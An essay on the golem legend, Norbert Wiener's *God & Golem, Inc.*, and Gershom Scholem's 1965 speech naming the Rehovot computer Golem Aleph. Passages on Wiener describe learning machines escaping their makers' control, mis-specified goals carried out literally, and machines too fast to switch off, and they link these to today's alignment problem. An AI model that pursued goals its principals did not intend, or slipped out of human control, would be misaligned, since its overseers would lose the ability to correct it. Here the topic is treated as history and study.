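# Scholem's Golem of Rehovot: The Computer as Golem, 1965

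## The golem legend before the computer

On 17 June 1965 the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, dedicated a new computer and named it Golem Aleph. Gershom Scholem had suggested the name, and in a speech at the ceremony he compared the machine with the golem of Jewish tradition. A golem is a human-like being made from earth and brought to life with holy letters or names. Scholem had moved from Berlin to Jerusalem in 1923 and, according to My Jewish Learning's *Challenging the Master*, virtually founded the academic study of Jewish mysticism, whose main tradition is Kabbalah. He had studied the golem since the 1930s and knew that its most famous story, about a rabbi in Prague, was also one of the latest.

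### From the psalm to the Book of Creation

The word *golem* occurs only once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where the speaker praises God for having known him before his birth and says that God's eyes saw "my golem" while he was still taking shape. Scholem took the word to mean something unformed and rejected the translation "embryo". Moshe Idel, a later scholar of Kabbalah and a critic of Scholem on this subject, thinks it may well mean an embryo that already has a human outline, because the Aramaic translation and later uses of the word support this reading. Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, observes that under either reading the word can mean an incomplete human being. The rabbis of the Talmud, the ancient compilation of Jewish law and lore, used *golem* for Adam in the first twelve hours of his existence, when he had a body but no soul.

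Artificial people appear in a different passage of the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), which is only twenty-three words long in Aramaic, according to *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* in The New Atlantis. Rava, one of the Talmud's leading rabbis, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zera. Zera speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a fellow scholar made him, and tells him to return to his dust. The passage does not use the word golem, and it contains no explanation of why Rava made the man and no criticism of him for doing so. In a companion story, two rabbis study the laws of creation every Sabbath eve, make a calf and eat it.

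Later readers drew conclusions from the man's silence. Rava supports his remark with a biblical verse about the sins that separate people from God, and Idel infers that sin keeps even a pious maker from producing a man who can talk. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zevi Ashkenazi used the same story to rule that a golem could not count toward the ten men required for communal prayer. He reasoned that if Rava's man had been human, Zera would have committed murder. Rabbi Gershon Hanokh Leiner objected in the late nineteenth century that a flawless Rava could have made a complete human being, and that Adam had no mother either.

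The Talmud passage gives no method for making a man. Readers found one in the Sefer Yetzirah, or "Book of Creation", a short and very obscure Hebrew text that Ambrus dates to between the third and sixth centuries. In it God creates the world out of the numbers one to ten and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. He pairs each letter with every other, which makes 22 × 21 ÷ 2 = 231 pairs, or "gates". At the end of the book Abraham uses the letters to create as God did. In the eleventh century Rashi, a commentator on the Talmud, named this book as Rava's source.

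### What the medieval ritual was for

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Hasidim of Ashkenaz, a circle of Jewish pietists strongest in the Rhineland, turned the book into a procedure for making a golem. According to Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, they left behind very long tables of the letter combinations and actually used them. They shaped a figure from soil that nobody had worked and recited the combinations over it in the right order. Scholem adds in his own encyclopedia article, now the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, that the makers walked around the figure "as in a dance", and that to undo it they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. The word "golem" first became the fixed term for such a creature in this circle.

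The makers of these golems gave them no work to do and returned them to the earth promptly after raising them. Scholem believed that the rite produced an ecstatic experience at the end of a long course of study, and that the golem itself had only a symbolic meaning. He described its purpose as "purely psychic", a phrase quoted in Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*.

Idel partly disagrees. He also thinks the makers had a religious aim, but he describes it as coming to know God by performing God's own act of creation. In the introduction to his book on the golem, published in Spanish by Siruela, he points out that Scholem wavered. In one essay, Scholem described the aim as a vision of infusing life into the golem, which is closer to magic than to symbolism. Idel prefers the term "technique" to "ritual" because Jewish law did not require anyone to make a golem.

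His best evidence that some Kabbalists meant it literally is Isaac of Acre, who wrote around 1300. Isaac held that Rava gave the man he made only an animal soul, whereas the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, his son according to legend, drew down a soul that could speak and reason. Isaac thus graded golems by their makers' spiritual perfection, which is hard to explain if he thought the golem was only a symbol. Ambrus nevertheless prefers Scholem's word "experience". He argues that Idel's "knowing God" depends on a Greek division between theory and practice that does not fit these people, and that Idel himself slips into writing of "the experience of the creative moment of God".

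### Jeremiah and the erased letter

Jeremiah and Ben Sira are the heroes of a strange medieval golem story. In *Golems and God*, Idel dates its earliest form to between the eighth and eleventh centuries and translates several versions. The most elaborate is by an anonymous thirteenth-century Kabbalist.

Jeremiah is studying the Sefer Yetzirah alone when a voice tells him to find a companion. He and his son study it together for three years. When they combine the letters, a man appears with a knife in his hand and Hebrew words on his forehead that mean "the Lord God is truth". The man scrapes the first letter, aleph, off *emet*, "truth", which leaves *met*, "dead".

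Jeremiah tears his garment and asks the golem why he has done this. The golem replies with a parable. An architect built houses, cities and squares, and he had no rivals until two men persuaded him to teach them his art. Then they broke with him and charged six groats for work he had done for a thaler, so people stopped honoring him and took their commissions to them. The golem tells his makers that God made them in His image, and that now they have made a man, people will say that "there is no God in the world but you". He tells them to write the letters backward. When they do, he turns to dust and ashes. Jeremiah concludes that people should study these things to understand the Creator's power, but not do them.

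Scholem read the words left on the forehead as a sentence, "God is dead", and saw in it a forerunner of Nietzsche's formula. Idel thinks this is wrong because the architect in the parable does not die; his customers desert him. He takes *emet* as another name of God and *met* as describing the creature, who is about to die. He also suspects that the warning was added from another source, since God earlier allows people to study the book if they do it in company, but the golem then forbids it. Idel finds a story that is probably related in an Arabic work on magic, the *Nabatean Agriculture*, in which a king stops a sorcerer from making a second artificial man in case it corrupts the faith of the masses.

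Idel seems to be right about the parable. Still, the golem predicts that people will put his makers in God's place, so the danger Scholem saw is in the story however one reads the inscription. Scholem's account needs more correction on motive. He wrote that anyone who makes a golem is in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam, but Jeremiah and his son have no such intention. Idel's example of real competition is Simon Magus, an ancient magician who supposedly boasted of having made a boy out of air, a nobler feat than God's work in earth.

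### Rabbi Elias's servant

Golems first worked for their makers in popular legend. Scholem traces these stories to German Jews of the fifteenth century, and by the seventeenth they were common knowledge. Several came to be told about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583. A Polish Kabbalist writing between 1630 and 1660 reports that Elijah's golem did hard work for him for a long time, and mentions no danger.

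The danger appears in a letter by the German Christian poet Christoph Arnold, which the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. Arnold describes making golems as a custom among Polish Jews. After certain prayers and fasts, they shape a man from clay and pronounce God's name over him. He cannot speak, but he understands orders and does the housework, and he may not leave the house. On his forehead they write *emet*. He starts very small but grows every day until he is bigger than everyone in the household, so they quickly rub out the aleph and he collapses into clay.

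Rabbi Elias, as Arnold calls him, waited too long and could no longer reach the golem's forehead. So he ordered it to pull off his boots, and when it bent down, he erased the letter. The whole weight of clay then fell on the rabbi as he sat on his bench, and crushed him.

Elijah's descendants told the story more gently. In a version that the journal Sapir (2023) prints in translation, Elijah sees the golem growing larger and stronger because of the divine name on its forehead, fears that it will cause havoc, and tears the parchment away. The golem falls like a clod of earth and scratches his face.

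It is hard to tell how much of the golem's menace comes from Christian storytellers. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, argues that Arnold's letter supplied the template for the modern story, and that Christian reports had already turned sinister in the early 1600s, when Samuel Brenz, a convert from Judaism, treated golem-making as sorcery. The family version shows that Jews also told of a golem that outgrew its master, but it dates from the eighteenth century, after Arnold's letter, so it can't prove that they told the story first. Scholem looked for the cause in the Jewish material. He thought the golem's growth expresses the unrestrained elemental power of the earth used to make its body.

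### The move to Prague

Judah Loew ben Bezalel (died 1609), known in Jewish tradition as the Maharal, was chief rabbi of Prague and a prolific author. Nothing he wrote suggests that he made a golem, and Leiman shows in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* that for a long time no one else mentioned one either. The chronicler David Gans praised Loew in 1592 without mentioning a golem, and there is none in Loew's epitaph or in the first full biography of him, which a Prague rabbi published in 1745.

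The omission of Loew's golem by two writers in the 1780s is more telling, because both had good reason to mention it. Yedidiah Tiah Weil, who was born in Prague and lived there for many years, argued in a sermon of 1780 that golems had existed close to his own time. He named the golems of Elijah of Chelm and Avigdor Kara, a fifteenth-century Prague rabbi, but not Loew's. When Saul Berlin gave examples of famous Jewish miracles in 1784, he chose for Loew a tale in which the rabbi brings Prague Castle down from heaven, and he credited a golem to a different rabbi.

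Scholem guessed that storytellers transferred the golem from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. That looks a little early, since Leiman finds the first firm evidence in 1836, and Gelbin likewise dates the beginning of the Prague tales to the 1830s, among young Jewish reformers and intellectuals. Leiman also suggests that the golem may have come to Loew from Kara, a local man whose fame had faded by the time printers were reissuing Loew's books. People had also told the castle story about another wonder-worker, Rabbi Adam, before they told it about Loew.

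The story Scholem had in mind in 1965 belongs to this Prague group, and a version of it was in print by 1837. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he told it roughly as follows. Rabbi Loew built a man of clay and put the Name, the unutterable name of God, into its mouth, and the golem came to life and served him. He put it to rest every Friday for the Sabbath, but one Friday he forgot, and the golem suddenly grew and went on a rampage. The rabbi was praying in the synagogue when he heard. He rushed out and tore the Name from the golem's mouth, and it turned back into a lump of clay.

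This golem was a domestic servant who fetched water and chopped wood. The idea of the golem as defender of the Jews of Prague came later still. The Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz used it in an 1893 satire, in which the golem stops a massacre but kills so many Gentiles that the Jews beg the rabbi to stop it, because otherwise none will be left to heat their ovens on the Sabbath. The version that spread came from Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who published a cycle of stories about Loew and the golem in 1909. He said they came from a manuscript by Loew's son-in-law, but the manuscript didn't exist and Rosenberg had made up most of the stories himself. In them, Loew and the golem defeat a priest named Thaddeus, who keeps trying to frame the Jews for ritual murder.

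Other people built on the forgery. Chaim Bloch plagiarized it in German, and someone fabricated a letter, dated 1583, in which Loew explains that heaven had ordered him to make a golem. Leiman knows of no evidence that Loew ever stopped a ritual-murder charge. Rosenberg's golem kills nobody, and there is hardly a hint that it might escape control. The image of the ghetto's protector running amok combines Rosenberg's story with the older servant tales.

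### Three different failures

Jeremiah, Rabbi Elias and Rabbi Loew all destroy what they made, but for largely different reasons. Jeremiah's golem has no defect. It is intelligent and truthful, and even explains how to unmake it. The problem is that its maker rivals God, or at least appears to. Better workmanship would make this worse, because people will more readily worship the maker of a more perfect man. The only remedy is not to make a golem at all. Isaac of Acre, who admired Jeremiah's achievement, dropped the prohibition.

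Rabbi Elias has a sound method for stopping the golem, which is to erase a letter, but the golem has grown too tall for him to reach it. By the time he manages to erase the letter, the golem is heavy enough to kill him. If he had erased it a few weeks earlier, he would have lost only a servant, as the other households in Arnold's account are willing to do.

Rabbi Loew could have removed the Name at any time that Friday, as he had every week before. The golem went on a rampage because the rabbi forgot, and it stopped as soon as he removed the Name.

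It is less clear whether the golem itself wants anything. Ambrus regards the golems of Chelm and Prague as perfect servants with no intentions of their own. The Prague golem's rage seems to imply a motive, but he thinks the broken Sabbath sets off the rampage automatically. He contrasts these golems with the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, who can reason and suffer, and who revolts deliberately.

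## Norbert Wiener's use of the golem, 1948–1964

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener included the golem of Prague in the history of machines in *Cybernetics* (1948), seventeen years before Scholem's speech. The book introduced his science of communication and control in animals and machines. A basic idea of that science is feedback, which *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot* (Collet, 2008) explains with an electric heater. The thermostat cuts the current when it detects that the room is warm, and turns the heater on again when the room cools. Wiener thought one theory could cover thermostats, anti-aircraft guns, computers and the nervous system.

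Wiener mentions the golem in the first chapter of *Cybernetics*, where he argues that people in every age try to imitate living things with the techniques they have. The age of magic had the "bizarre and sinister concept of the Golem", a clay figure that the rabbi of Prague brought to life by blasphemously using God's name. Newton's age had clockwork figures on music boxes, the nineteenth century had heat engines, and Wiener's own had guns that followed a radar beam. He then sets the golem aside, writing that magical automata are not on the main line of development that led to modern machines and seem to have had little influence on serious philosophy. Clockwork interested him much more, because Leibniz had modeled a whole philosophy on it.

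Collet writes that Wiener, who learned only at fifteen that his family was Jewish, later liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of Rabbi Loew. Wiener's remarks in *Cybernetics* are less admiring, and associate the golem with blasphemy. The medieval golem makers had a religious aim and would hardly have accepted that word.

Wiener's short 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* reworked lectures he had given at Yale and at a seminar near Paris in 1962. It appeared in the last year of his life and, according to The Marginalian (2019), won a National Book Award the year after. Wiener discusses only situations in religious writings that resemble situations in cybernetics, not religion as a whole. He asks what we can understand about the religious situations by studying machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and people and machines working together. From the start he sets aside absolutes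 such as omnipotence and omniscience, which he considers only loose ways of describing very great power and knowledge.

### A creator who can lose

Wiener defines a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule and adjusts that rule to score better on a measure of performance. The definition doesn't mention minds. Games fit it well because it is clear who has won.

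Wiener's main example is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple game-playing program rates each legal move on factors such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. With Wiener's weights of 9, 4 and 4, a move rated 1 for command, 1 for mobility and 3 for pieces scores 9 + 4 + 12 = 25 and beats a move rated 2, 1 and 0, which scores 22. An opponent who finds a trick that works against these weights can use it forever. A learning program periodically searches its past games for weights that fit the won games better than the lost ones. If it changes the weights to 10, 3 and 2, the first move scores 19 and the second 23, so the program now prefers the second move and the old trick may fail.

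After ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat the man who wrote it. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that learning machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. He was answering people who believed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. In the book he grants that the designer, in a sense, built in the program's intelligence, but argues that Samuel should have had no trouble winning if he had foreseen all its habits. Samuel disagreed with the article and replied in *Science* the same year with "A Refutation". *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work on AI and the law, cites this reply.

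Wiener's evidence supports a smaller claim than the one he made in 1960. Samuel's checkers program did things he had not foreseen, but it still played to win, as he had intended. Samuel was also no expert, as Wiener admits, and he was able to beat it again after some instruction and practice.

The religious question is whether a creator can play a serious game with his own creature. In the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil for human souls, and orthodox Jews and Christians hold that God made the Devil. If God is all-powerful, the Devil is a fool to play, though tradition makes him a master of subtlety. If the contest is real, Wiener argues, God might lose it, and so is less than omnipotent. Samuel's defeats by his own checkers program refute the assumption that a maker must be able to outplay what he makes. But Samuel was a limited creator, so his defeats don't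 show that God could lose, and Wiener himself remarks that an omniscient player would find checkers trivial.

### Copies that work

Wiener disputes the popular view that machines can't make others in their image, as God did when He made man and as living things do when they reproduce. He distinguishes two kinds of image. Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth, carved a statue of his ideal woman, which was a pictorial image. When the gods brought her to life, she became an operative image, one that does what the original does. An operative image need not look like its original. For instance, an electric circuit printed in metallic ink can work as the circuit it depicts.

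Wiener treats a machine as anything that converts incoming messages into outgoing ones, so copying a machine means copying how it converts them. To copy an unknown machine, he proposes feeding random electrical noise into it and, at the same time, into a set of standard devices. Over a long enough time, the noise will approximate any possible message, so the machine's response to it shows how the machine would respond to any message.

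The devices have a convenient mathematical property. If you multiply the outputs of two different devices and average the product over time, you get zero, while any device's output multiplied by itself averages one. Suppose the unknown machine's output F is a mixture of the device outputs G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on:

F = a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + a₃G₃ + …

Multiplying F by G₂ and averaging eliminates every term except the second, which leaves a₂. The same method gives the other amounts. The apparatus can then set its own dials to these amounts, and the combined devices will behave like the original, as closely as their number and the engineering allow. The copy can serve as the pattern for further copies, and small errors pass from one copy to the next, which gives Wiener a mechanical counterpart of heredity and variation.

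Wiener called this an existence proof because it showed only that machines can reproduce somehow. Biochemists and philosophers told him that the process had nothing to do with life. He accepted that machines and living things reproduce differently in detail, but thought it presumptuous to deny that one process could help explain the other. He expected that comparing God's creation of man, the begetting of children and the copying of machines would disturb people as Darwin had.

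The comparison with divine creation is rather strained, because a golem maker starts from soil, whereas Wiener's machine starts from a bank of finished circuits that engineers have built to take on any pattern. But the idea of an operative image helps explain how anyone could call a computer a golem. A computer is a poor picture of a person because it has no face or limbs, yet it is still an operative image of one if it does some of a person's work. Wiener himself doesn't apply the distinction to the golem.

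### What the father asked for

The part of the book on people and machines begins with sorcery, which Wiener first treats as a sin. In his account, the sorcerer at a Black Mass believes in the power of the consecrated bread as firmly as any Christian does, and sins by using it for himself. Wiener sees the same sin in people who use automation merely for profit or to unleash nuclear war. He especially criticizes "gadget worshipers", who admire machines for being free of human limitations and may also hope to shift the blame for terrible decisions onto machines.

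He also thinks magic is dangerous to the magician, even a decent one. He writes that magic is "singularly literal-minded", because it fulfills a request as worded even when the person meant something else or should have asked for something else. His best example is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The sergeant-major, the second owner, won't talk about his own wishes and tries to burn the paw, but the father of the family rescues it.

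The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident. The company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish for their son back, and something knocks at the door in the dark. They know it is their son, though not in the flesh, and they use the third wish to send it away.

The father would most like to have both the money and his son, but if he could have only one, he would much rather have his son. His wish mentions only the money, so his son's death is as good a way to fulfill it as any other. The second wish doesn't specify the state in which the son should return. The third removes the ghost, and the parents are left with £200 and a dead son.

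Wiener had been using such tales for years, and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he advised leaving a genie in its bottle. He is wrong to claim that all of them show magic to be literal-minded. In the *Arabian Nights* tale, the genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him, and he grants the fisherman no wish. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know the words to stop it. The boy's order did lack a limit, but he would have been safe if he had known how to cancel it.

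Wiener brings the two dangers together in the 1960 article. He warns that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too quickly and irrevocably, we had better be sure that we have given it the purpose we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In the military example, a machine trained on war games wins on points but destroys the country it was supposed to defend.

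The owner of the bottle factory can switch it off, but he doesn't learn in time that he needs to. In a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener used this point to answer people who said that learning machines could pose no new danger because we can always turn them off. He argued that we can do so effectively only if we know that the danger point has come, and that fast machines may not give us time to find out.

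Wiener's remedy in *God & Golem, Inc.* is to keep a person inside the process. Because a good translation is harder to define than a win at checkers, he wants an expert translator to teach the translating machine and to choose among the versions it offers. He recommends the same for medical diagnosis, and predicts illness and deaths if a machine makes the diagnosis alone. "Render unto man the things which are man's", he writes, adapting the Gospel, and give the computer what belongs to the computer. The remedy depends on having someone competent to judge. Wiener says there are no experts on nuclear war, the case that worried him most, because nobody has fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

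### Wiener and the alignment problem

AI researchers now call the difficulty of making a system do what people intend the alignment problem, and several trace it to Wiener. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave the computer scientist Stuart Russell an award for his work on AI safety, AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025) named Wiener, Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Nick Bostrom among those who had noted Russell's core problem earlier. *Governing AI Agents* introduces the problem by quoting Wiener's 1960 warning in full. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also gives him credit for the technology, describing the past decade's advances as closer to his program of the 1940s than to the 1956 Dartmouth program for AI.

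Russell (2022) similarly argues in *If We Succeed* that engineers cannot keep building systems to optimize a fixed objective, because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. The father in Jacobs's story had this difficulty with a one-sentence wish. Wiener called for more careful thought and a human critic, while Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about the objective.

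Wiener's argument covers only part of the modern problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes specification failures, in which people give a system the wrong goal, from generalization failures, in which the goal is right but the system learns to pursue a different one. None of Wiener's examples is a generalization failure. The monkey's paw is a pure specification failure, since it delivers exactly the £200 wished for, and Samuel's program changed its weights but never its aim of winning.

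### What the golem adds

Apart from the title, the golem appears only twice in *God & Golem, Inc.* Wiener first mentions it when he imagines a scholar two hundred years earlier who claimed to make machines that learn or reproduce. The Inquisition would have condemned the scholar, Wiener says, unless he had persuaded some great patron that he could make gold, as Rabbi Loew persuaded the Emperor Rudolf. Wiener adds that Loew claimed to have brought a golem to life, but no such claim survives in Loew's writings. On the last page, Wiener calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague".

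Ambrus nevertheless considers the golem a "distillation" of Wiener's thinking, a symbol of a machine that blindly carries out its instructions and yet learns, takes on a human face and can defeat its maker. This description fits the book's themes, but Wiener never says that the golem obeys, learns or escapes control, and he tells neither the story of the forgotten Sabbath nor that of Rabbi Elias. Ambrus calls Wiener's machines "golems" in places where Wiener writes only of machines. Even in the legend, the golem of Prague learns nothing and has no offspring, and it goes on a rampage because of the rabbi's forgetfulness, not a badly worded wish.

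Wiener gives a narrower reason for his title. He had discussed creative activity "from God to the machine" under one set of ideas, instead of dividing it among God, man and machine. The golem suits that purpose better than the other tales do. The fisherman finds his genie, a holy man enchanted the paw, and the apprentice enchants an existing broom. People do manufacture Čapek's robots, but Wiener gives them one sentence. Only the golem is a creature that a man makes and brings to life in imitation of God, so it belongs with the chapters on learning and reproduction, where Wiener compares human makers with the Creator. It adds little to the argument about wishes.

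The story of Rabbi Elias, who could no longer reach the letter he had to erase to stop his golem, would have been a good example for Wiener's argument about switching machines off.

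## The Rehovot computer and Scholem's address, 1965

Chaim Pekeris, a Lithuanian-born mathematician who had trained in the United States, was largely responsible for the computer that Scholem named. He became familiar with electronic computers in 1943, and in 1946 he joined a weather-research project at Princeton under John von Neumann, whose design many early computers followed. He moved to the Weizmann Institute in 1948 and pressed for a computer there because he thought science and technology would modernize the new state. Corry and Leviathan (2019) recount in *WEIZAC* that the idea sounded foolish in a poor country that was rationing food, and that Israeli science, as people then understood it, could do without such a machine.

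### From WEIZAC to Golem Aleph

WEIZAC, the Weizmann Institute's first computer, followed von Neumann's Princeton design and began running in 1955. For precision machining, its builders went to a shop that made fans and bicycle parts, according to the Institute's *The Weizac Days*. Pekeris used WEIZAC to calculate the energy of the helium atom to about ten significant figures, an accuracy unheard of at the time. He also worked out how the whole Earth should vibrate after a great shock, and four laboratories detected such vibrations after the Chilean earthquakes of 1960. The engineering magazine *The Institute* credits WEIZAC with 46,151 hours of scientific computing and with finding an area of the South Atlantic where the tide does not change.

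Pekeris and the engineer Zvi Riesel began thinking about a successor to WEIZAC after only two years. The Institute switched WEIZAC off in late 1963 and used an American computer, a CDC 1604, until the new one was ready. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Parts of $1,333,000 Computer Arrives in Israel from United States* describes a machine that cost $1,333,000 and arrived in 100 cases, probably the CDC 1604. A Rothschild foundation paid for it.

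The Institute's engineers based the successor on a computer designed in Illinois. The Illinois machine was accurate to 13 decimal places, and they reached 19 at the same speed, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*. A computer rounds its results at each step, and the small errors can add up over a long calculation. Six more decimal places make each rounding error a million times smaller. The new machine cost $800,000. Unlike the American computer, it could plot ocean tides and currents, but it could not forecast the next day's weather. Pekeris said he would build a "Super Golem" for that.

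Sources disagree about when the new computer started running. The National Library of Israel says it was completed in 1963, the Institute says it replaced WEIZAC in 1964, and Corry and Leviathan say it was activated in 1965. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, announcing that the computer was in use, wrote that the Institute had bought the American computer the year before, which points to 1964. If 1964 is right, the computer had been working for some months when Scholem came to dedicate it.

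### A name with a condition

According to the National Library of Israel, Scholem heard that the new computer was finished and suggested that Pekeris call it Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed, on the condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name.

Itamar Even-Zohar, an Israeli literary scholar, recalls in *Golems* that people in Israel were calling computers "the golem" in the 1950s, before Scholem suggested the name. He thinks the nickname was a retort to the Hebrew term for a computer at the time, "electronic brain", since *golem* also means a stupid person. In a popular song of his childhood, a golem is told to take a hammer, go to work and not stand idle. The name had also appeared in newspapers well before the ceremony. The National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM* reproduces a headline from the daily Maariv of 30 December 1963 about preparations in Rehovot to present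 "Golem B". Either Scholem had made his suggestion by then, or he gave a respectable origin to a nickname that people at the Institute already used.

The American monthly *Commentary* published the address in January 1966 as "The Golem of Prague and the Golem of Rehovoth". A German version, *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot*, followed in 1970. Scholem included the English text, which takes up six pages, in his collection *The Messianic Idea in Judaism* (1971).

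### Rabbi Loew's heirs

Scholem opened with "Once upon a time there was a great rabbi in Prague." *Ignorance and Bliss*, a Wilson Quarterly essay by the historian of ideas Mark Lilla, quotes this line and summarizes what came next. Scholem said that Rabbi Loew gave the clay figure the power of his own mind, though that power came ultimately from God, and then told the story of the forgotten Sabbath. He called the making of a golem "an affirmation of the productive and creative power of Man", a phrase Michael Rosen quotes in the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*.

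Scholem also named von Neumann and Wiener, both Jewish and both dead by 1965, as Rabbi Loew's spiritual heirs, who had "contributed more than anyone else to the magic" behind the modern golem. According to Collet, Theodore von Kármán, a mathematician who advised the young von Neumann on his studies in Berlin, was a direct descendant of Loew and very proud of it. Von Kármán regarded Loew as the first genius of applied mathematics, because he thought Kabbalah and number theory were much alike.

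The genealogy is partly right as history. Von Neumann had a direct connection with Rehovot, since Pekeris had worked under him and WEIZAC was a copy of his machine. Wiener's place is less clear, because, as Collet points out, he never put his theories into practice. She also warns against crediting the computer to him and von Neumann alone, since Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing and several others have a claim. Wiener had placed the golem outside the main line of development, and Loew probably never made one. Scholem knew that better than anyone in the audience, and he surely meant the genealogy as a compliment.

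The other story Scholem used, about Jeremiah, is darker. According to Collet, Scholem found it significant that the phrase "God is dead", his disputed reading of the words on the golem's forehead, first appears in a Kabbalistic text warning against making a golem. It is an odd story to tell at a ceremony honoring the makers of a computer he compared to a golem, and Scholem went on to congratulate them.

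### Two digits for twenty-two letters

Scholem compared the twenty-two Hebrew letters that Kabbalists combined to make a golem with the computer's two digits, zero and one. He said the old Kabbalists would have been glad to hear of "this simplification of their own system", and he called it progress.

The arithmetic supports Scholem, because four binary digits can be arranged in only 2⁴ = 16 ways, too few for the twenty-two Hebrew letters, but five can be arranged in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A computer can therefore store any Hebrew letter as five binary digits, and it could run through all 231 letter pairs of the Sefer Yetzirah far faster than a person performing the golem ritual. Using two symbols instead of twenty-two makes every text five times as long.

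The comparison fails because zero and one lack the power of the letters in the Sefer Yetzirah, which are the material of creation. Engineers chose binary digits because a circuit can easily be in one of two states, and a machine that counted in tens could give the same answers. Collet tries to defend the comparison by arguing that if nature is written in mathematics, as Galileo held, then binary digits are building blocks of the world too. That makes them a good means of describing the world, as in Pekeris's description of a tide, but they still do not create what they describe.

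### The Name and the electric current

Scholem said that electricity does for the new golem what the Name did for the old one. The comparison is weak in this form, because electricity also powers a lamp. Collet gives a more interesting version. Scholem described the Name as the name of God fully interpreted and differentiated, and remarked that a differentiated system of signs also makes the electric golem act. In this version, the Name corresponds more to the computer's program than to its current. Even-Zohar similarly jokes that Rabbi Loew probably invented software long before von Neumann, since his golem worked only with a piece of paper in its mouth.

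The paper bearing the Name resembles a computer program in one respect, since removing either leaves only inert material. But a program also specifies a task, whereas the golem of Prague had the same Name in its mouth whether it fetched water or chopped wood, and needed the rabbi to tell it which to do.

### Looks and size

Scholem conceded that the computer did not look like a man. "External beauty has been denied to him," he said, and he hoped to learn in due time what spiritual beauties lurked inside. The remark is a joke, and the rest of his comparison does not depend on it.

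His remark about size is more useful. The golem of Prague grew before its rampage, but Scholem expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them. He had some reason to expect this. Corry and Leviathan report that a sharp fall in component prices let the Institute build an identical second machine soon after the first at a much lower cost.

In the legends, the golem's growth was often the danger, as Rabbi Elias found. A computer's power does not depend on its size, so one that shrinks is not necessarily safer. Pekeris already wanted a machine that could solve problems Golem Aleph could not, and it would have been the more powerful of the two even if it had turned out smaller.

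### Learning and speech

Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes. He said the new one "seems to be able, in some ways, to learn and to improve himself". He congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on being more successful than the ancient ones.

This was true of some computer programs in 1965, such as Samuel's checkers player, but much less clearly true of the computer in Rehovot, whose known work was calculation by methods that people had devised. In the late 1960s Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt used it for a program that calculated the energy of a molecule and the forces acting on it. Ada Yonath used it, along with the American computer, to generate possible structures for collagen, a protein, that agreed with X-ray measurements. All three later won Nobel Prizes. In this work, the people did the learning. People also had to make the improvements to the computer,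 and the next machine, Golem B, ran into difficulties and became fully operational only in 1976.

Scholem was more reserved about speech and the spontaneous intelligence he thought it revealed. According to Collet, he found both golems sadly deficient in these. The artificial man had been portrayed as silent ever since the Talmud's story of Rava. Charlotte Klein, reviewing the 1971 collection *The Messianic Idea in Judaism*, understood Scholem to mean that computers can only carry out the will of their scientific masters and lack the divine spark that allows human beings to think independently and to love.

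This is hard to reconcile with the congratulations. If a machine learns, it may do things that its masters never thought of, as Samuel found when he lost at checkers. Scholem could have answered that such learning is still not spontaneous, because somebody had to set it up. That would be a fair answer, but it would leave open how much a machine might do without spontaneity.

### How serious was the warning?

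Scholem told his audience that a golem, though controlled by its creator, "may have a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control and develop destructive potentialities". He ended by asking the Golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". Collet connects this plea to the warning, saying Scholem hoped that the computer would not escape and spread destruction, since it had no more wisdom than the golem of Prague. Rabbi Richard Baroff praises Scholem's foresight in *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* and points out that Scholem had a background in mathematics and logic.

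In the lines before the plea, Scholem teases his host like a guest at a party. He said he had complained all his days that the Weizmann Institute would not fund the Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic he had long proposed to set up there. It had preferred "what they call Applied Mathematics and its sinister possibilities" to his more direct approach, and he joked that it had no idea what it was letting itself in for when it chose Pekeris over him. So he resigned himself, made his request, and said "Shalom". Klein and Lilla both call the speech charming, so they probably did not hear it as a frightening warning.

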